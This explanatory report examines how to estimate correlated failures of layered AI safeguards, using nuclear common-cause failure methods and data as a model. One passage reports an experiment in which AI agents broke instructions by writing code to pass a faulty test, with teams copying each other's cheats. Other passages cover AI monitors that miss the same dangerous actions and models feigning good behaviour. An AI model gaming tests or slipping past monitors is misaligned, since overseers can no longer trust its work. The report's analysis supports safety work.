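# The lack of operating data for estimating how AI failures depend on one another

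## What dependence between failures is and what data it takes to estimate it

Engineers who must prevent a serious accident seldom rely on a single device. They install a second pump or a backup generator that should work when the first one fails. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted the same strategy, which engineers call defence in depth. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and use another model to monitor its actions. Each of these is a safeguard, a measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour by an AI system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth in describing their approach to safety. How much protection the safeguards provide depends on how often they fail together. Nuclear engineers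 estimate this from decades of pooled failure records, but no comparable record exists for frontier AI.

If two safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 100 and their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same case is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if 5 percent of each safeguard's misses come from something that defeats both at once, such as a language that neither handles well. These shared misses contribute 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The remaining misses can still coincide by chance, which adds (0.95 × 0.01)², or 0.9 in 10,000. The total is about 5.9 in 10,000, nearly six times the figure for unrelated misses, and 85 percent of it comes from the shared misses.

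Adding safeguards also helps much less when their failures are related. A third safeguard of the same quality would cut the joint miss rate a hundredfold if all misses were unrelated. If 5 percent of each safeguard's misses are common to all three, the rate only drops from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive the general result for AI systems that audit other AI systems. They show that, however many auditors one adds, the chance that a fault escapes them all cannot fall below the probability of the event that makes all of them miss it. Dung and Mai illustrate the two extremes with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques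 add no protection.

### Beta factors and alpha factors

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail at about the same time because of one shared cause. Dependence is a wider term for the extent to which one failure makes another more likely than if the two were unrelated, whatever the reason.

The 5 percent in the example is a beta factor, the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that fail the whole group. If two components have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, their joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.01, a beta factor of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Even this small correlation makes the joint miss rate about six times what it would be if the misses were independent, because the independent term p² is only 0.0001.

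A beta factor assumes that either one component fails alone or the whole group fails. In a group of three or more, several components can also fail together while others keep working, so for these groups the nuclear industry mostly uses alpha factors or a closely related method. The alpha factor alpha_k is the share of a group's failure events in which exactly k components fail from the same cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as n_k divided by the sum of all the n_j, where n_k is the number of events with exactly k such failures.

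| Safeguards that failed in the event | Events | Alpha factor |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 0.90 |
| Two | 7 | 0.07 |
| All three | 3 | 0.03 |

The beta factor from the same log is different because it is a fraction of component failures, not of events. The 100 events contain 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 component failures, of which 9 belong to events that took out the whole group, so beta is about 0.08. An analyst who treats the seven double failures as total failures gets 0.20. Anyone who quotes a figure for dependence therefore has to specify the parameter and the counting rule.

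### What an estimate needs

An analyst first has to define the component group, the set of redundant components whose joint failures will be counted. A report by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes such a group as components with a high potential for failing together, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Adding a component that has little in common with the rest makes failures of the whole group rarer, even though the equipment hasn't changed. For AI safeguards, the analyst also has to define failure, which is less clear-cut than whether a pump starts. For example, a monitor may raise a faint alarm that a human then ignores.

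The log must include single failures as well as joint ones, because single failures make up most of the denominator. If it held only disasters, in which every safeguard failed by definition, the estimated alpha factor for total failure would be 1. Most single failures are near misses, in which some safeguards failed but others prevented harm. Outsiders do not notice them, so they are recorded only if the operator does it.

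Alpha factors are ratios, so an analyst also needs the exposure to calculate a probability of failure. Exposure is the number of demands, hours or group-years (one group observed for one year) in which a failure could have occurred and been recorded. If the 100 events above came from 10,000 demands, all three safeguards fail on 3 demands in 10,000. If they came from 10 million demands, the alpha factors are the same but the probability is a thousand times lower.

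Each event also needs a cause, recorded in a consistent code. Two safeguards that fail on the same afternoon for separate reasons count as two single failures, and the recorded causes are needed to tell these from a shared failure. The NRC's database sorts causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. Estimates can differ considerably by cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues estimate that about 1.1 percent of failure events from all causes disable exactly two pumps, compared with 3.5 percent of those from environmental causes.

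Finally, past data apply to the present only if the components stay fairly similar over time. The NRC bases its estimates on a rolling 15-year window, which is reasonable for valves and pumps. A developer that replaces its model and retrains its filters every few months changes the components long before it can collect 15 years of data.

The mix of cases also has to stay stable. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that reviewers with no component in common still miss the same hard inputs. For example, two separate safeguards might catch every easy case and each miss 1 hard case in 10, independently of one another. If a tenth of all cases are hard, each safeguard misses 1 case in 100 overall, and both miss 1 in 1,000, which is ten times what multiplying their overall miss rates predicts. If the hard share rises to a fifth, the joint miss rate doubles and its ratio to the multiplied figure drops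 from ten to five, even though neither safeguard has changed. An attacker who looks for hard cases also raises their share, so a figure from ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to what happens under attack.

### Why joint failures are the scarce item

Good safeguards rarely fail, and joint failures are rarer still, so a test may find none. Suppose testers run n cases and see no joint miss. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. It falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on reviewing the harms of medical treatments, gives it for samples of more than 30.

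If the two safeguards that each miss 1 case in 100 have no joint misses in 300 cases, then by the rule their joint miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. That is the miss rate of one safeguard alone, so the test does not show that the other one adds anything. To show a joint rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 cases without a joint miss. They will probably not get this result even if the misses are independent, because 30,000 cases should then produce three joint misses on average.

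A more modest aim is to rule out the joint miss rate of 5.9 in 10,000 that follows from a beta factor of 0.05. This takes about 5,100 cases with no case missed by both safeguards. Each safeguard would miss about 50 of those cases, enough to estimate its miss rate to within about 30 percent, but the testers would have at best an upper bound on the joint rate. They can save effort by trying the second safeguard only on cases the first one missed, but they still need about 50 such cases, and the second safeguard must catch them all. More testing therefore helps only insofar as it produces more failures.

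The rule also assumes that a joint failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. This matters more for safeguards than for most equipment, because when every safeguard misses a case, none flags it, and the failure enters the record only if somebody discovers the harm another way. We would therefore expect the logs to show no joint failures whether the safeguards never fail together or fail together unnoticed.

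Nuclear operators compensate for scarce data by pooling events from many plants and combining the counts with a prior, a probability distribution for the parameter that analysts set before they use those counts. Even so, Ma and colleagues describe the falling number of common-cause events as one of the biggest difficulties for future estimates.

### Shared causes and failures that spread

Components can also fail together because the failure of one brings down the next. A recent experiment with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, shows both routes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes agents that worked on programming problems in which one of the tests of the code was faulty. The instructions forbade code written to pass the faulty test. Seven percent of agents working alone broke this rule, compared with 33 percent of agents in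 teams (133 of 408) in the first round, before any agent could have seen a teammate's work. A follow-up experiment traced the difference to a line that only the teams had been given, which said in effect that any code that passes the visible tests will be accepted. Lone agents who received that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The first-round cheating therefore had a shared cause, though nobody had added the line to encourage cheating.

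From the second round on, every agent could open a file of its teammates' submitted code, with labels showing which code had passed. If one agent's cheat passed, the others could see it and copy it.

A shared cause and a failure that spreads from one component to another can look identical in a table of joint failures. Suppose two safeguards each fail independently on 1 case in 100, and each failure causes the other safeguard to fail 2.5 percent of the time. Both then fail on about 6 cases in 10,000, practically the same as with a beta factor of 0.05. The remedies differ, however. Cutting the connection between the safeguards would return the joint failure rate to 1 in 10,000 if failures were spreading, but would do nothing about a shared cause. The forecasts also differ, because spreading depends on which components are connected and how quickly someone repairs the first one to fail. To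 distinguish the two, an analyst needs to know the order of events or, better, to control what each component is exposed to, as the experimenters did. Nuclear databases partly provide for this with a cause code for the state of another component, which applies when, for example, a diesel generator fails because its fuel tank is empty.

### Three different groups in AI

People who ask whether AI failures are independent may have any of three groups in mind, and the evidence for each looks quite different.

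One group consists of the safeguards around a single model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that screen an AI agent's proposed actions miss the same dangerous action, using 560 such actions and no attacker adapting to the safeguards. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but both missed 5.2 percent (29 actions). When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. A layer of fixed rules and an AI judge both missed only 1.3 percent (7 actions), close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. With only seven shared misses, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.6 percent, so the true rate could be nearly twice the one expected under independence. Still, the difference between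 the two pairs is large, and both were tested on the same actions.

Another group consists of models from different developers. Dependence between their failures matters when one company's model checks another's, or when many users rely on several models and hope that their mistakes cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1 percent of the total, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible reasons, but does not code a cause for each error.

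Such studies also don't all measure the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline a researcher picks and the set of models compared. Much depends on whether the baseline already accounts for some questions being hard for all models.

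The remaining group is alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give a model acceptable aims and behaviour. Several techniques might fail for the same reason, for example because a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Dung and Mai have compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could cause such failures, using argument rather than failure counts. Counts would be hard to collect because the natural trial of an alignment technique is an entire trained model, and the result may stay unknown until long after training has ended. By contrast, a safeguard that screens actions is tested with every action, and a model that answers questions is tested with every question.

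The trials and the likely causes differ between these groups, so a dependence figure from one cannot be used for another. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, even with far more uniform data. Ma and colleagues report that, compared with the generic values, the average alpha factors analysts start from are 40 to 70 percent lower for pumps and two to three times higher for strainers, the screens that keep debris out of cooling water. These pumps and strainers are all mechanical parts from one industry, and their figures come from a single database with a single set of definitions.

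## How nuclear operators turn shared event records into numbers

Common-cause failures are so rare that most countries with nuclear plants do not see enough of them to estimate how often they happen. Several countries therefore started the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994, and it has run under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since 1997. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) lists nine current members: Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. These countries operate 202 reactors, about 48 percent of the world's total. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025) gives 282 reactors for the previous phase, which ended in 2022. Only the Netherlands, which has one power reactor, has left the list since then, so the two figures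 were probably counted differently.

### The terms of the exchange

A country gets access to the other members' data by contributing complete data of its own. For example, if it submits everything it has on emergency diesel generators from 1990 to 2010, it can see all members' diesel generator records for those years, however few reactors it has. Each member also submits a formal statement that its data are complete.

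Under the completeness rule, the data include the routine records that an estimate needs, such as single failures and the many years without a failure. A signed statement does not guarantee that the data are complete, and the Nuclear Energy Agency still advises analysts to check whether a set of events covers all of a country's experience.

The members keep the database confidential. Only organisations that have contributed data can use it, and the public reports leave out plant names, system codes and dates. According to the ICDE Project's *Project introduction* (2023), a new member needs the consent of all existing members and pays an entry fee. Confidentiality makes operators more willing to report embarrassing events, but it also prevents outsiders from recalculating the results from the raw records.

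Shared coding guidelines specify what each record must contain and where one component ends and the next begins. For example, the circuit breaker that connects a diesel generator counts as part of the generator. Without this rule, one country might log a stuck breaker as a generator failure and another as a breaker failure. A Swedish consultancy runs the database and checks submissions against the guidelines.

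The members file two kinds of record. An event record describes what failed, how badly and why. A population record describes a component group, whether or not anything went wrong in it. It lists how many components the group has, who made them, how often the plant tests them, how long they were observed and how many single failures occurred. Analysts need the population records to calculate the exposure and to count the single failures, which make up most of the denominator of an alpha factor.

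Chatri and colleagues name four conditions for such an exchange. Enough countries must be willing to take part, each must collect more detailed data than it publishes, a legal framework must protect proprietary information, and members must commit for the long term. None of these conditions is specific to nuclear technology, and an exchange between AI developers would have to meet them too.

### What the members have collected

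By 2026 the database held 2,197 events from 209,430 group-years. In 173 of them every component in the group failed, which the project calls a complete failure. In another 267, at least two components failed but others did not. The remaining 1,757 events, four out of five, were milder or less clearly linked. The database contains so many near misses because the project records any event in which a shared cause impaired two or more components, even if they were only starting to deteriorate.

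| Component type | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 17,437 | 793 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 32,497 | 3,250 |
| All types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,211 |

The pumps have had more complete failures than the diesels, 48 against 36, but the members have observed pumps for more than five times as many group-years. Diesel groups have failed completely about once in 200 group-years, and pump groups about once in 840. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fourfold difference, because the 95 percent intervals for the two rates do not overlap. The interval runs from about 1 in 290 to 1 in 150 for diesels and from about 1 in 1,140 to 1 in 630 for pumps.

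Diesels fail together more often than pumps mainly because shared problems arise more often in diesel groups. A shared cause impaired a diesel group about once in 18 group-years and a pump group about once in 87. After that, the chance that the whole group failed was similar, at 9 percent for diesels and 10 percent for pumps. Analysts could find this only by counting near misses as well as the 84 complete failures.

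These rates are per year, but a risk analyst usually wants the probability that a group fails when the plant needs it. The rates also mix groups of different sizes, and two components are more likely to fail together than eight. Turning the records into a usable parameter takes several more steps.

### From an event report to a count

The US procedure is the best documented. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and estimates alpha factors from it. Its analysts first search the event reports that plants file with the NRC and a failure database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. Some of the industry's records are proprietary. INPO was asked in a January 1996 letter, since released by the NRC (2024), to let users of its earlier database have the common-cause data.

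*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists four criteria an event must meet to count as a common-cause failure (CCF). First, two or more components in the same system at the same plant must have failed or deteriorated. Second, this must have happened close enough in time to put the system's task in doubt. Third, the failures must share a single cause and something that exposed the components to it, such as a common design or maintenance routine. Fourth, the cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the components' boundaries. If two pumps stop because their shared power supply has failed, analysts instead include the power supply in the risk model as a separate component.

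The analysts then code the event by recording its cause and grading how badly each component had deteriorated, how close together the failures came, and how sure they are that the cause was the same. According to *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021), two data analysts review every event, a risk analyst looks for inconsistencies, and experts from outside the laboratory, usually from industry organisations, carry out a final review.

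Analysts turn the grades into an impact vector, a list of weights for the different numbers of components that may have failed. If exactly two of three pumps failed outright, the vector is [0, 1, 0], and if all three did, it is [0, 0, 1]. Many events are less clear, such as when an inspector finds one pump broken and the other two worn but still running. Suppose the analysts judge that each worn pump had a 10 percent chance of failing when called on. The chance that only the broken pump would have failed is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The chance of exactly two failures is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, and the chance of three is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The event's vector is [0.81, 0.18, 0.01], so it counts mostly as a single failure.

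Analysts also give less weight to a joint failure and more to single failures when they are unsure about timing or cause. If two pumps failed some days apart and the analysts are only half convinced that the cause was the same, the event counts roughly as half a joint failure and half a pair of single failures. The numerical values come from *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a coding manual by Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh (2007). In its draft guidance, the international project found no grounds to recommend other values.

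### Moving events between group sizes

Analysts can use an event at a plant with four diesel generators to learn about a plant with two, but they first have to translate it, which they call mapping. Between 2006 and 2020, the US database recorded one common-cause event in which 480-volt circuit breakers opened or closed when they should not have. The numbers Ma and Kvarfordt print for it correspond to two failures in a group of four, translated as follows.

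| Group size | None fail | One fails | Two fail | Three fail | Four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 4 (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Mapping down uses ordinary probability. A random pair drawn from the four breakers includes both of the two failed breakers one time in six, exactly one of them four times in six, and neither one time in six.

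Mapping up requires an assumption, because nobody observed the fifth or sixth breaker. The analysts assign each additional component a probability of failing from the same cause, one third in this case. Until 2003 the highest recommended value was 0.85, which the analysts then judged very conservative and cut to 0.5. Such a change can greatly alter the estimate. When both diesels of a pair fail, the event counts as 0.72 of a complete failure in a group of four with the old value (0.85 × 0.85) and as 0.25 with the new one (0.5 × 0.5), which reduces its contribution to the estimate for total failure by almost two thirds.

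Ma, Atwood and Schroeder acknowledge doubts about mapping, and about mapping up in particular. These doubts may have arisen because, in the data they reproduce for 1995 to 2005, a shared cause disabled the whole group less often when the group was larger. Complete failures made up 25 of 80 common-cause events in groups of two, 3 of 40 in groups of three, and 2 of 59 in groups of four. For the prior distributions, analysts no longer map complete failures from small groups to large ones. They fit a curve to the observed shares instead, probably because mapping would have added too many complete failures that never happened.

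The number of events in a database is a poor guide to how much evidence it holds about joint failure, because an event may count for very little after scoring and mapping. The US database has three common-cause events in which main steam isolation valves, which shut off the steam from a boiling-water reactor, failed to close. For a group of two valves, these add up to 0.01 of a joint failure. Three events in which diesel generators started but then stopped running add up to 1.38.

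### Updating a prior

The counts are too small to use alone, so the analysts combine them with a prior. For a group of two components, the prior for alpha_2 (the share of failure events in which both fail) works like an imaginary record of 0.469 joint failures and 22.4 single failures. The prior's mean is 0.469 / 22.87, or 0.0205. The analysts derived this prior from US events of all component types between 1997 and 2015.

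They update the prior by adding the observed counts to the imaginary ones. For 2006 to 2020, the database lists one joint failure and 153.4 single failures of diesel generators to start.

| | Joint failures | Single failures | Mean alpha_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.469 | 22.4 | 0.0205 |
| Observed | 1 | 153.4 | 0.0065 |
| Updated | 1.469 | 175.8 | 0.0083 |

The updated estimate is much closer to the observed share than to the prior because the observed record is almost seven times as large as the imaginary one. The estimate is still very uncertain after 15 years of operation across the US industry. Ma and Kvarfordt give a 90 percent interval from 0.0009 to 0.022, a more than twentyfold range. If the one observed joint failure had not happened, or had gone unreported, the estimate would be 0.0027, a third of its present value. With one more joint failure, it would be 0.014.

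A further calculation turns the alpha factor into a probability. An alpha_2 of 0.0083 means that about 1.6 percent of each diesel's failures are shared, because every joint event includes a failure of each diesel. If, for example, each diesel fails to start on 5 of 1,000 demands, the two fail together from a shared cause on 0.016 × 0.005, or about 0.8 in 10,000 demands. Independent failures would coincide on another 0.25 in 10,000. The pair is therefore about four times as likely to fail together as it would be if all failures were independent.

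When there are hardly any data, the estimate is simply the prior. Only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, which feed water to the steam generators when the main supply is lost. In 15 years these plants recorded no joint failure and at most one single failure in each category, so the estimate for failure to start is the prior mean of 0.0205. The first version of the 2020 update gave 0.0057 because it mistakenly included plants with only one such pump. Those plants had contributed some 60 single failures but could never have contributed a joint one, so including them made shared failures look almost four times rarer than in the corrected estimate. An AI developer would make the same mistake by counting a filter's misses in products where no second safeguard was running.

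Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found that the software was still using priors from 2005 although several reports had printed newer ones. For groups of two, the 2005 prior had a mean of 0.041 and the newer one a mean of 0.026. The 2020 update uses new priors based on data up to 2015, but the update itself covers 2006 to 2020. It therefore counts events from 2006 to 2015 twice, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

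### Alpha factors for a known cause

An ordinary alpha factor averages over all causes of failure. This suits a general risk model, but the NRC also assesses particular events. When one of two pumps has failed because of debris in the water, for example, the NRC needs to estimate how likely the other pump was to fail for the same reason. Operators objected that the ordinary alpha factor also includes design flaws and human errors unrelated to the event.

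The causal alpha factor for a given cause is the number of events in which that cause disabled exactly k components, divided by the number of all failure events from that cause. Suppose a database has 200 failure events, 20 of them environmental, and two of those 20 are joint failures. The causal alpha factor for the environment is 2/20, or 10 percent. If the other 180 events also include two joint failures, the factor for those events is 2/180, or about 1.1 percent. The overall alpha factor is 4/200, or 2 percent, which is the average of the two causal factors weighted by their shares of all events.

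For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the environmental figure is about three times the overall one. Ma and colleagues put the figures for design and human causes in between, at 1.5 and 1.9 percent. Across component types and failure modes, the environmental figure ranges from about the same as the overall one to 16 times as high. An assessor who knows the cause can therefore reach a very different conclusion from one who uses the overall figure.

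Splitting events by cause leaves fewer events for each cause. To have enough, analysts pool different types of components and ways of failing. The five cause groups also often do not match the shortcoming that the NRC is assessing. Ma and colleagues consider these uncertainties larger than those in estimates separated by component type, which they recommend using for now. The NRC is still considering whether to use causal alpha factors, but has no further research planned.

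### What the pooled records revealed about causes

The exchange has also changed engineers' view of why whole groups fail. Chatri and colleagues report that the most common cause of complete failures is human action in design or operation, not defective manufacturing. They think nobody would have found this without combining detailed records from many plants. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, almost 60 percent of complete failures involve human failure, such as an inadequate procedure, poor maintenance or a mistaken action.

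Its anonymised examples are mundane. At one plant, an error in a test procedure disabled the automatic start of every emergency diesel while staff were testing a different power supply. At another, dust from sandblasting outside the diesel building got into the engines through the air supply. At a third, technicians replaced both level sensors on a tank without updating the calibration procedure, so neither could monitor the level correctly. The functional test did not reveal the fault because it only simulated draining the tank. In each case, the redundant equipment relied on the same procedure, air supply or calibration.

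How large a role human action appears to play depends partly on how events are classified. Ma and Kvarfordt sort US events by their immediate cause and find that environment, human action and design account for similar numbers of complete failures, with environment slightly ahead. They would class an intake clogged with debris as environmental even if better maintenance would have prevented it, and a design error as design even though a person made it. The international finding is broader because it includes human action at any stage. Both sets of records suggest that bad parts are not the main reason whole groups fail.

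Several of the project's special studies bear on how to prevent such failures:

- Of the 53 events that followed plant modifications, 22 percent were complete failures, compared with about 10 percent in the database as a whole. The project recommends modifying redundant equipment at different times, so that a test can expose a mistake before it reaches every component.
- In 59 events, the regular tests could not have found the fault. The usual reason was a deficient procedure, and in no case was it that the tests were too far apart. More frequent testing would not have helped.
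- In 25 events, a single mechanism affected several systems or could have done so. Systems that looked different sometimes contained the same part, such as one type of breaker.

These findings apply to AI more readily than the numbers do. A developer creates similar opportunities for a shared failure by updating all its safeguards on the same day, or by building two different-looking monitors on the same underlying model. The nuclear record can help developers decide where to look for such failures, but it contains no estimate of how often they would happen in AI systems.

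### Mixed populations, judgement and delay

A pooled estimate describes an average plant, but plants differ in design, manufacturer, maintenance and regulation. If half the groups fail completely once in 100 years and half once in 10,000, the pooled rate is about once in 200 years, which is wrong for all of them. Analysts can split the data into more uniform sets, but each set has fewer events. The Nuclear Energy Agency advises analysts to split the data only as far as the data allow.

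In two trials, the project's members used the international data to estimate parameters for diesels and centrifugal pumps. Chatri and colleagues report that the analysts had to discard events and populations that did not apply, and that some of the data sets were significantly mixed. The estimates were similar to published ones. That similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the published estimates come from German and Nordic sources, and plants in those countries also contribute to the international data.

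Countries also have different reporting rules, so a minor impairment may be reportable in one country and not in another. This affects the near misses that make up most of the database more than complete failures, which are hard to overlook. A country with strict rules can appear to have more shared problems only because it records more of them.

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder concede that, despite all the reviews, identifying and coding events still depends on engineering judgement, since analysts can read the same report differently. The NRC also warns that its treatment of component groups and of failures across neighbouring reactors creates significant uncertainty and may overstate common-cause failure in some assessments. Its data come from groups within one reactor, and the links between equipment at two reactors are probably weaker in most cases.

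The work is also slow. For a new component type, the exchange takes 1.5 to 2 years to go from the first draft of the guidelines to the start of data sharing, and another 2 to 4 years to publish a report. Even the summary of the phase that ended in 2022 came out only in June 2025, though the responsible committee had approved it in December 2022. Such delays are tolerable for pumps and valves that stay in service for decades, but would not be for AI models.

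### A thinning record

The number of events in the US database has fallen steeply, as the figures from Ma and Kvarfordt show.

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The annual number fell by 90 percent. Some reactors closed during this time, but far too few to account for the drop. Better maintenance and lessons from earlier events are plausible explanations, though the counts alone cannot rule out a change in what plants report or how analysts classify it. A real decline would be good for safety, but whatever the cause, analysts have fewer recorded events to base their estimates on.

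Analysts have repeatedly had to choose between including old data and having little data. The first estimates used events from 1980 onwards. As the failure rate fell, successive updates moved the starting date to 1985, 1991, 1997 and 2006, because older events no longer represented current plants. The 2020 update dropped many narrow categories because they had no common-cause events and at most one failure of a single component, so an update would have merely returned the prior. Even the largest category of its kind, failures to start across all motor-driven pumps, had only four common-cause events in 15 years.

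If events continue at the rate of 2017 to 2020, a 15-year window will hold about 50 of them, spread over about 20 types of component, compared with at least 135 in the window from 2006 to 2020. Ma and colleagues think that meaningful estimates may then require a new method. Pooling data across countries helps, but the international record is also growing slowly. It gained 129 events between February 2022 and 2026, 13 of them complete failures. Some component types in that record have hardly any exposure. Digital control systems, for example, have only 59 group-years.

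The laboratory planned to carry out the next US update in 2026, covering 2011 to 2025. The 2020 update still appears to be the latest in print. Slides by the Electric Power Research Institute (2026), the US power industry's research organisation, also use counts that end in 2020, although the institute took them from the database in April 2025. The new window will drop the years 2006 to 2010, when events were still fairly common, and add the five years after 2020. Unless the decline has reversed, analysts will have fewer joint failures to count, and their estimates will depend more on the priors.

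## Where nuclear records also fall short: software and digital controls

Instrumentation and control systems measure temperatures, pressures and flows in a nuclear plant, start equipment when it is needed and shut the reactor down in an emergency. Many plants are replacing their analogue controls with digital ones, which run software on processors. Digital controls are the nearest nuclear precedent for AI safeguards because both can fail through a fault in their logic while the hardware works perfectly. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Idaho National Laboratory whether existing records could supply failure rates and common-cause parameters for digital controls. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026 as NUREG/CR-7313, concludes that for now they cannot.

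### Identical software, identical faults

Software fails because of design faults rather than wear. A design fault is present from installation and stays hidden until some input or sequence of events triggers it. Suppose a protection system has four channels running the same program on the same inputs, and one demand in 100,000 triggers a fault in that program. All four channels fail on that demand, so the system fails as often as a single channel would. Analysts therefore often assume a beta factor of 1 for identical redundant software. Timing faults, such as a hang, may not affect every channel in the same way.

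The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Computer-Based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project* (2012) describes a plant where the software installed in a core protection calculator, a computer that can shut down the reactor to protect the fuel, did not match its written requirements. The plant had to declare all four channels inoperable.

Specialists disagree about whether such faults have a meaningful probability. According to a 2024 white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute, as summarised by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers generally think they do not. In their view, a design fault causes a failure every time its trigger occurs, and each fault is specific to one design, so a generic failure rate is no use. Risk analysts distinguish less sharply between design faults and random failures, and they estimate the likelihood of both from data, models or expert judgement. The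 two views can be reconciled, because the failure is certain once the trigger occurs but nobody knows how often the trigger will occur. To estimate that frequency from experience, an analyst has to know how many demands the software has faced.

### What the analysts found

The Idaho analysts searched two sources. One was the licensee event reports that US plants must file with the NRC when certain safety-related events occur. Plants filed 1,580 of them between 2016 and 2023. A keyword search picked out 206, and the analysts read these and found that 43 involved digital controls. Hardware was at fault in 23 of these and software in 20. Digital failures caused 19 unplanned reactor shutdowns in this period, about 5.6 percent of the total.

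The other source was IRIS, the industry database run by INPO, which also covers routine problems that plants do not have to report to the regulator. The analysts started with 2,104 records from 1997 to 2023 that plants had filed under a digital, cyber or instrumentation cause, and kept 636 as potentially relevant. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 counted in both groups.

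These counts depend heavily on the screening. Almost four in five of the licensee reports that matched a keyword were irrelevant, as were 70 percent of the industry records that plants filed under the digital category. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) acknowledge in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that their search may also have missed events described in other words. They used judgement in borderline cases and do not report how often two reviewers would have agreed. Anyone who counts keyword matches in a database of AI incidents should expect errors of a similar size.

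### Why 636 events did not yield a failure rate

For pumps, valves and generators, IRIS contains the number of demands and running hours. For software it contains neither, and it does not link software to device identifiers. If analysts instead used the running hours of the hardware that a failed program controlled, they would leave out every program that had never failed, because the database has no record of those programs. This would make software look less reliable than it is.

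Trends in digital failures are hard to interpret without data on how many digital systems plants were running and for how long. Digital events rose from 1.4 percent of licensee reports in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight. Plants were also installing more digital equipment, so the failure rate per system may have risen or fallen.

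The industry records appear to show the opposite trend, falling from a peak of 57 candidate events in 2001 to two in 2023. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that better design and maintenance may explain the decline. But plants reported eight digital events to the regulator for 2023, so at least six of those are missing from the industry candidates for that year. Some of the decline may therefore come from how plants file or classify their records.

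For commercial aviation, Oak Ridge National Laboratory found 67 computer-related incidents in a US database and divided them by about 336 million hours of service between 1980 and 2004, which gives about two incidents per 10 million hours. The true rate is probably higher because reporting was voluntary. The aviation analysts had about a tenth as many events as the Idaho analysts, but they could calculate a rate because they knew the hours of service. They still could not estimate how often two computers fail together, which would require records of component groups.

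The causes of failure are also mostly missing. The industry records give no known cause for 433 of the 489 hardware-related events (88.5 percent) or for 109 of the 178 software-related ones (61.2 percent). Only 69 software-related events in 27 years have a stated cause, and 20 of those are listed just as an undefined software issue. Without causes, analysts cannot tell common-cause failures from coincidences. The known causes may not be representative either, since some faults are easier to diagnose than others.

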